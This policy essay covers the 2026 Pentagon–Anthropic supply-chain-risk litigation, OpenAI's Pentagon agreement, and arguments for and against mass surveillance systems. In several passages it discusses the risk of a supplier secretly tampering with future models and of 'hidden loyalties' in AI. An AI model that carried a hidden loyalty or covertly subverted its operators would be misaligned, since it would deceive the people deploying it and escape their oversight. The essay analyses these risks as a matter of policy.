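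On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Labeling Anthropic a risk to national security is hard to reconcile with compelling it to supply Claude because national security depends on it.

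Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### Two designations and two courts

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, the Pentagon issued two designations under separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

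| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

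On 26 March, Judge Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military supplies "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

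Lin's final ruling in August favored Anthropic on almost every point. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched a law meant for saboteurs. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

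The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a *future* version. This fear has some merit in general, since it closely resembles Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties. But the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the argument gave no reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here." Its hopeful tone suggests that Michael didn't believe he was negotiating with a saboteur.

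She ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and accepting that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. Even after her ruling, Michael said the label remained in force, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a very different view of the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Section 4713 doesn't require bad intentions. He read "manipulate" as meaning only to control a product skilfully. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Katsas judged the company by "what Anthropic does,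 not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas also relied on a disputed incident. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin had found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. The majority thought the episode still left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

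Katsas also didn't consider it decisive that Anthropic can't alter an installed model, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them. He didn't accept that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, because the company had campaigned for AI regulation for years and the Pentagon excluded the company only after it refused a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". A company that openly writes a restriction into its contract is not deceiving its customer. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

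The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on the facts. One statute refers to "any person" and the other, more narrowly, to "an adversary", and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin saw the government as making an example of a critic, while the majority saw it as a customer reacting to a refusal. Michael's memo supports both accounts, because in it he complains about both Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

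Under the majority's reading, restrictions trained into a model can themselves be the security risk. A model that refuses illegal orders also denies a function to a government that wants it, so a supplier that followed O'Keefe's proposal could receive the same designation. The Pentagon would first have to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted "a clean break" with Anthropic as reasonable, which suggests this requirement is not very demanding. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, calls the law a "potentially coercive mechanism" in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Congress could remove the problem by requiring government AI to act lawfully, since a supplier could then hardly be called a security risk for complying.

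Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, while Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the much wider ban on dealing with other agencies and military contractors.

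### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and called for "human responsibility for the use of force" (The Intercept, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The company also listed a third forbidden use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

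OpenAI describes four safeguards on the Pentagon's use of its models. It runs the models in the cloud and doesn't hand over copies. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse requests. Employees with security clearances stay involved, and the contract sets limits. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It also says it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

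If this description is accurate, OpenAI has a chance of noticing a violation, which Anthropic lacked. That could be worth more than stricter terms that nobody can check. But outsiders have to trust the company's account, and The Intercept told its readers not to "expect any proof".

Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" these principles "in law and policy", and OpenAI cites existing law as one reason for its confidence. If the contract forbids only what the law forbids, it would not cover the legal kinds of surveillance that worried Amodei, and it would protect less whenever Congress or the Pentagon's lawyers loosened the rules. OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack is also the kind of control that the D.C. Circuit treated as a risk in Claude, so OpenAI may keep its safeguards only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

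### Should a supplier have a say?

Company limits on military AI let an unelected executive such as Amodei constrain a president whom voters elected to command the armed forces. Hegseth made this objection when he wrote that the American people and their commander-in-chief would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". Generals also would not want to wait for a software company's approval during an attack. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans.

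Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a moderate version of the argument. He agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic's admirers would oppose some restrictions that other suppliers could impose. For example, a supplier whose owner supports the president could forbid inspectors general from using its model to investigate the president.

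On the other hand, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on the executive that doesn't depend on the executive's own appointees. The president can now remove most of the officials meant to oversee the agencies, and AI is changing what surveillance can do faster than Congress is changing the law. A company can also decline to sell something without taking over military decisions, which Amodei accepted in his public statement are made by the Pentagon, not private companies.

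Each side's argument depends on how easily the government can change suppliers. Anthropic's refusal was hardly a veto or a check, because the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. If the government had only changed suppliers, it would have respected both the voters' choice and the company's conscience. The designation went further, because it could cost Anthropic business with customers who had no part in the dispute. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That prospect may deter other suppliers from refusing, even if Anthropic eventually wins in court.

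### When rivals will supply

Anthropic's two bans lasted about two years while the Pentagon accepted them, but only a few months after it objected. The public learned from Anthropic's refusal to lift the bans that the Pentagon wanted them removed. An intelligence agency's own staff could have revealed such a demand only by leaking it. But there is no public evidence that the bans ever stopped a surveillance programme, or that the Pentagon had one planned.

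A limit set by one supplier is weak because the government needs only one willing company. If five companies could do the job and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is 3 percent. Two of the protections in Forethought's plan therefore conflict. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to take control of an army through a hidden loyalty, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a model that won't refuse.

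AI companies have less reason to support one another against a government than the citizens in Weingast's model do. Citizens who stay out of another group's fight only avoid the burden of joining it, while an AI company that stays out of a rival's fight can also win the contract. The companies' employees may find it easier to cooperate. Workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although they did so as individuals and OpenAI's deal went ahead.

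A supplier has more bargaining power when nobody else can match its product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at cybersecurity. Within weeks senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about how they might work together on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

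## When is a powerful system worth building despite the risk?

Laws, cryptography and suppliers' contracts can all fail to restrain a government that has a powerful surveillance system, but going without one is also risky. If the system prevents a large enough danger, a country might reasonably build it despite a substantial chance of misuse.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known case for building such a system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and they could not have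 kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it.

His argument for surveillance then runs as follows:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some invention may let one person or a small group cause mass destruction, and nobody can un-invent it.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it whatever the punishment. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Secrecy, background checks and controls on materials would stop some such inventions from doing harm, but not one that anybody could make from ordinary things.
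4. The only general protection is to catch people while they are preparing an attack, which may require watching everyone all the time.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He illustrates the remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send police or a drone. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. At that price, covering a country of 300 million people would cost about $42 billion a year. Having a cheap language model read everything those people write would cost about 55 cents per person.

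This argument also weakens the objection about false alarms. A list with only 1 percent of the names right is useless for ordinary policing. But Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 3,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 300,000 innocent people.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government survive a rebellion. He writes that building "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests that designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's use. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the overall risk of tyranny rose, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is.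 He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, and says almost nothing about the arguments against surveillance because he considers them well known.

American history gives mixed support for building early. The government set up warrantless surveillance within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, much as Bostrom would predict. But if Ed Loomis's account of ThinThread is right, the NSA's earlier and more careful design supplied parts for the program built in panic instead of preventing it.

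### Is the danger real, and could one country stop it?

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reluctantly reaches a conclusion similar to Bostrom's. He expects technology to keep getting cheaper and more powerful, and to be as useful for harm as for good, until one person can destroy everything. He doubts that defences would keep up, because destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. His answer is constant monitoring, especially of government officials, but he ends by asking readers for a better one.

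The economist Robin Hanson questioned the premise that small groups are becoming more destructive. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing this, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also warned against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. His demand for evidence was fair, but he made it before AI models could do skilled hacking, so the lack of such data then is weak reassurance now.

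Even if the danger is real, a country that builds the system alone gets only part of the protection. If 8,000 people would release a virus that could kill billions, and surveillance stopped 99 percent of them, the remaining 80 would still be more than enough to cause the catastrophe. Surveillance would have to be nearly perfect and cover every country. Bostrom accepts this, and compares a state that refused surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists. A democracy acting alone would take on the full risk of misuse at home while remaining exposed to attackers abroad.

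Bostrom's argument justifies only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. It doesn't justify tracking protesters or people with unpaid fines, though a camera around everyone's neck would record them too.

### Can a state be too weak to protect liberty?

A less extreme argument for building powerful systems applies even without inventions that could end civilisation. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to crush society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. A free country has to keep the power of the state and the power of society in balance as both grow.

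*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of decisions. It could give a state unprecedented surveillance, but it could also help criminals invent false identities or hide money in structures that no investigator can follow. In *AI and Leviathan Part III*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond predicts that governments that adapt slowly will break apart or shrink to a few basic functions. A country that refuses all powerful tools might therefore lose its liberty to gangs or companies rather than to its own police.

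This is a good reason to want a capable state, but a tax office can get better at tracing hidden money without knowing everyone's whereabouts. Bullock and colleagues also give reasons to be careful with enforcement. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law had always forbidden this, but police had used discretion in enforcing it. If AI enforces every such rule against everyone, laws that were tolerable become oppressive, even under a government that doesn't want to punish its critics.

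The same framework gives reason to doubt that democracies can rely on norms. Bullock and colleagues describe free institutions as a balance that depends partly on technology and is not necessarily self-enforcing. They cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI makes protest easy to suppress, a country could leave the corridor even if its officials remain as honourable as before. But the framework doesn't measure how close a country is to either edge, so people can use it to argue for more state power or for less.

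### Caplan and the government that never ends

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already warned that a remedy could do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inevitable or lucky.

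Caplan argues that totalitarian governments have trouble with succession. A regime needs new leaders who still believe in it. But if it competes with free countries, it must let rising officials learn from them or fall behind, and some of those officials stop believing in it. A world government would have no rivals. Technology could also help a regime choose its successors. In a passage quoted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan imagines a ruling party using genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically. An AI system that read every official's messages would find doubters more directly.

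In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, this is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 0.5 percent a century. He warns that people who call for the world to unite against catastrophe should consider "that unification itself is the greater threat."

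Caplan was writing about a world government, while a single country that built a surveillance system would still have free neighbours. But Bostrom's remedy works against the worst inventions only if it operates everywhere, and he also proposes strong global governance. The more countries adopted his proposal, the fewer outside rivals would be left to help end a tyranny. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress".

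Caplan's comparison depends on how he rates the other dangers. He wrote in 2008 that of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks engineered viruses are a much more likely catastrophe than he does could accept his 5 percent estimate and still side with Bostrom.

### How much has mass surveillance helped?

Nobody can test a surveillance system against an invention that doesn't exist yet, but there is evidence about how well surveillance works against terrorism. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, then with all five members, reviewed two American surveillance programmes and reached very different conclusions about their value.

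The bulk collection of telephone records was one such system. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) explained to Congress how far a single search could reach. Once one of 22 officials had approved a number, analysts could look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person calls 100 others, three steps reach up to a million people (100 × 100 × 100).

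Despite the programme's enormous reach, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board also concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis, though two members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

The other programme was Section 702, which targets particular foreigners. In July 2014 PCLOB called the information the programme produced "valuable and effective" for protecting the country and found no evidence of intentional abuse. But it was concerned about searches for Americans' communications, and the FBI's improper searches from 2020 to 2022 justified that concern.

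The same board, with the same access to secret files, therefore rated the targeted programme, Section 702, well above the one that collected nearly everyone's phone records. This suggests that collecting more data doesn't necessarily make a country safer. But Section 702 provides the contents of messages, not just a list of calls, so targeting may explain only part of the difference. The finding on phone records also predates language models, which might find plots in bulk data that analysts missed. A government that claims they can do this should be able to show it on past cases before it collects everyone's data.

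### A break-even calculation

The two-state model of erosion and recovery makes it possible to compare benefits with risks. Suppose that a system produces a benefit of 1 every year, after subtracting its running costs. A year under a government that misuses it costs *C*, measured in the same units. If the system raises the long-run share of such years from *x*₀ to *x*₁, it is worth building only if

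*C* × (*x*₁ − *x*₀) < 1, or *C* < 1 / (*x*₁ − *x*₀).

In the model's starting case, a country without the system has a 1 percent yearly chance of turning bad and a 1 in 8 chance of recovery, so it is in the bad state 7.4 percent of the time. The table shows what happens if the system changes only the chance of recovery.

| Yearly chance of recovery with the system | Share of time in the bad state | The system pays if a bad year costs less than |
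|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 59 |
| 6% | 14.3% | 14.5 |
| 2% | 33.3% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.3 |

If the system saves 100 lives a year, for example, and cuts the chance of recovery to 6 percent, it is worth building as long as a year of misuse is less bad than losing about 1,450 lives. If it cuts the chance to 1 percent, the limit falls to about 235 lives, and the system would have to save six times as many lives to make up for the difference. If recovery became impossible, as in Caplan's worst case, the limit would fall to just over 1 life, because the country would eventually enter the bad state and stay there.

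The system might also make bad governments less likely by preventing terrorist attacks, which can frighten voters into accepting harsh leaders. But even if it halved the chance of the government turning bad, a 1 percent chance of recovery would still leave the country under a bad government a third of the time.

The limit of 2.3 in the last row is for the long run, which is far off. If we count only the first 50 years and start with a good government, the limit rises to about 8. This makes the system look better mainly because it leaves out the people who would live under it later. The formula also understates the system's harm, because it assumes that a bad year is equally harmful with or without the system.

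Bostrom's argument can still reverse this result because it changes the size of the benefit. He counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population, which in a country of 300 million would be 45 million people. A system that removed a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of such an event would save 45,000 lives a year on average. Even in the worst row of the table, it would be worth building as long as a year of misuse did less harm than about 106,000 deaths. If the system removed a risk of one in a million, the limit would be about 106 deaths. Nobody knows which risk figure is closer to the truth, and a system in one country could remove only the part of the risk that comes from attackers it can detect.

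### Four choices

A government that accepts some of this reasoning still has several ways to act on it, and they depend on norms to different degrees.

| Choice | What it needs from norms | If those norms fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | Later governments leave the system unbuilt, even after an attack | A bad government has to build it first |
| Build narrowly | Officials don't widen its purpose or connect it to other data | A bad government gets a tool with limited data |
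| Build with an expiry date | Legislators are willing to let it end, and agencies then stop | The system becomes permanent |
| Build with divided control | Several bodies stay independent and refuse improper requests | One leader controls the whole system |

**Not building** the system requires the least from norms. Bostrom thinks a system like his panopticon would take many years to set up, so a government that wanted one for bad reasons might lose an election first. But he also gives the best objection, that an attack could come with only hours or days of warning, too late to start building. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II*, Hammond argues that liberal societies leave invasive surveillance to competing companies more than they prevent it. A country that refuses to build a system therefore also has to stop its agencies from buying the same data.

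**Building narrowly** means watching the dangerous activity instead of the whole population. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. A file on virus researchers would be little use against an opposition party, so this should affect recovery much less than cameras everywhere. Huemer objects that nobody can list every dangerous technology in advance. Bostrom agrees that such measures cover only some threats and may work only for a while. Officials may also widen a narrow system later, as Hungary did when it extended facial recognition to petty offences.

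An expiry date gives little protection if renewal becomes routine. The order for bulk telephone records expired about every 90 days, and the surveillance court renewed it more than 25 times before the public learned of the programme in 2013. According to Medine, no judge had written an opinion explaining why the collection was legal until August of that year, seven years after the court first approved it. Section 702 replaced a temporary law from 2007, and when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, collection continued under the existing court approval. A stricter expiry date would end collection that day and require the stored data to be deleted, but a deadlocked legislature could then accidentally leave the country unprotected against a real threat.

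**Divided control** is Bostrom's own suggestion, and it lets a country keep the most capability. It also relies most on norms, because the bodies that share control have to exist, stay independent and do their jobs for as long as the system lasts. Congress gave the privacy board its present form in 2007, but the Senate confirmed no members until August 2012. The board should have reviewed the secret telephone programme, but it had no members for most of the time the programme was secret. Medine, its first full-time chairman, took office five days before the first stories from Snowden's leaks appeared.

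The best objection is that when an attack is hours away, a judge, an opposition appointee and a state official may not have time to study the evidence and agree. They would feel pressure to approve searches in advance, which would remove most of the protection. A country could let one of them act alone for 24 hours, much as the EU's AI Act lets police start using facial recognition in an emergency before they have approval. But a dishonest official could copy a lot of data in a day, so the emergency rule would have to limit access to a few people's records at a time.
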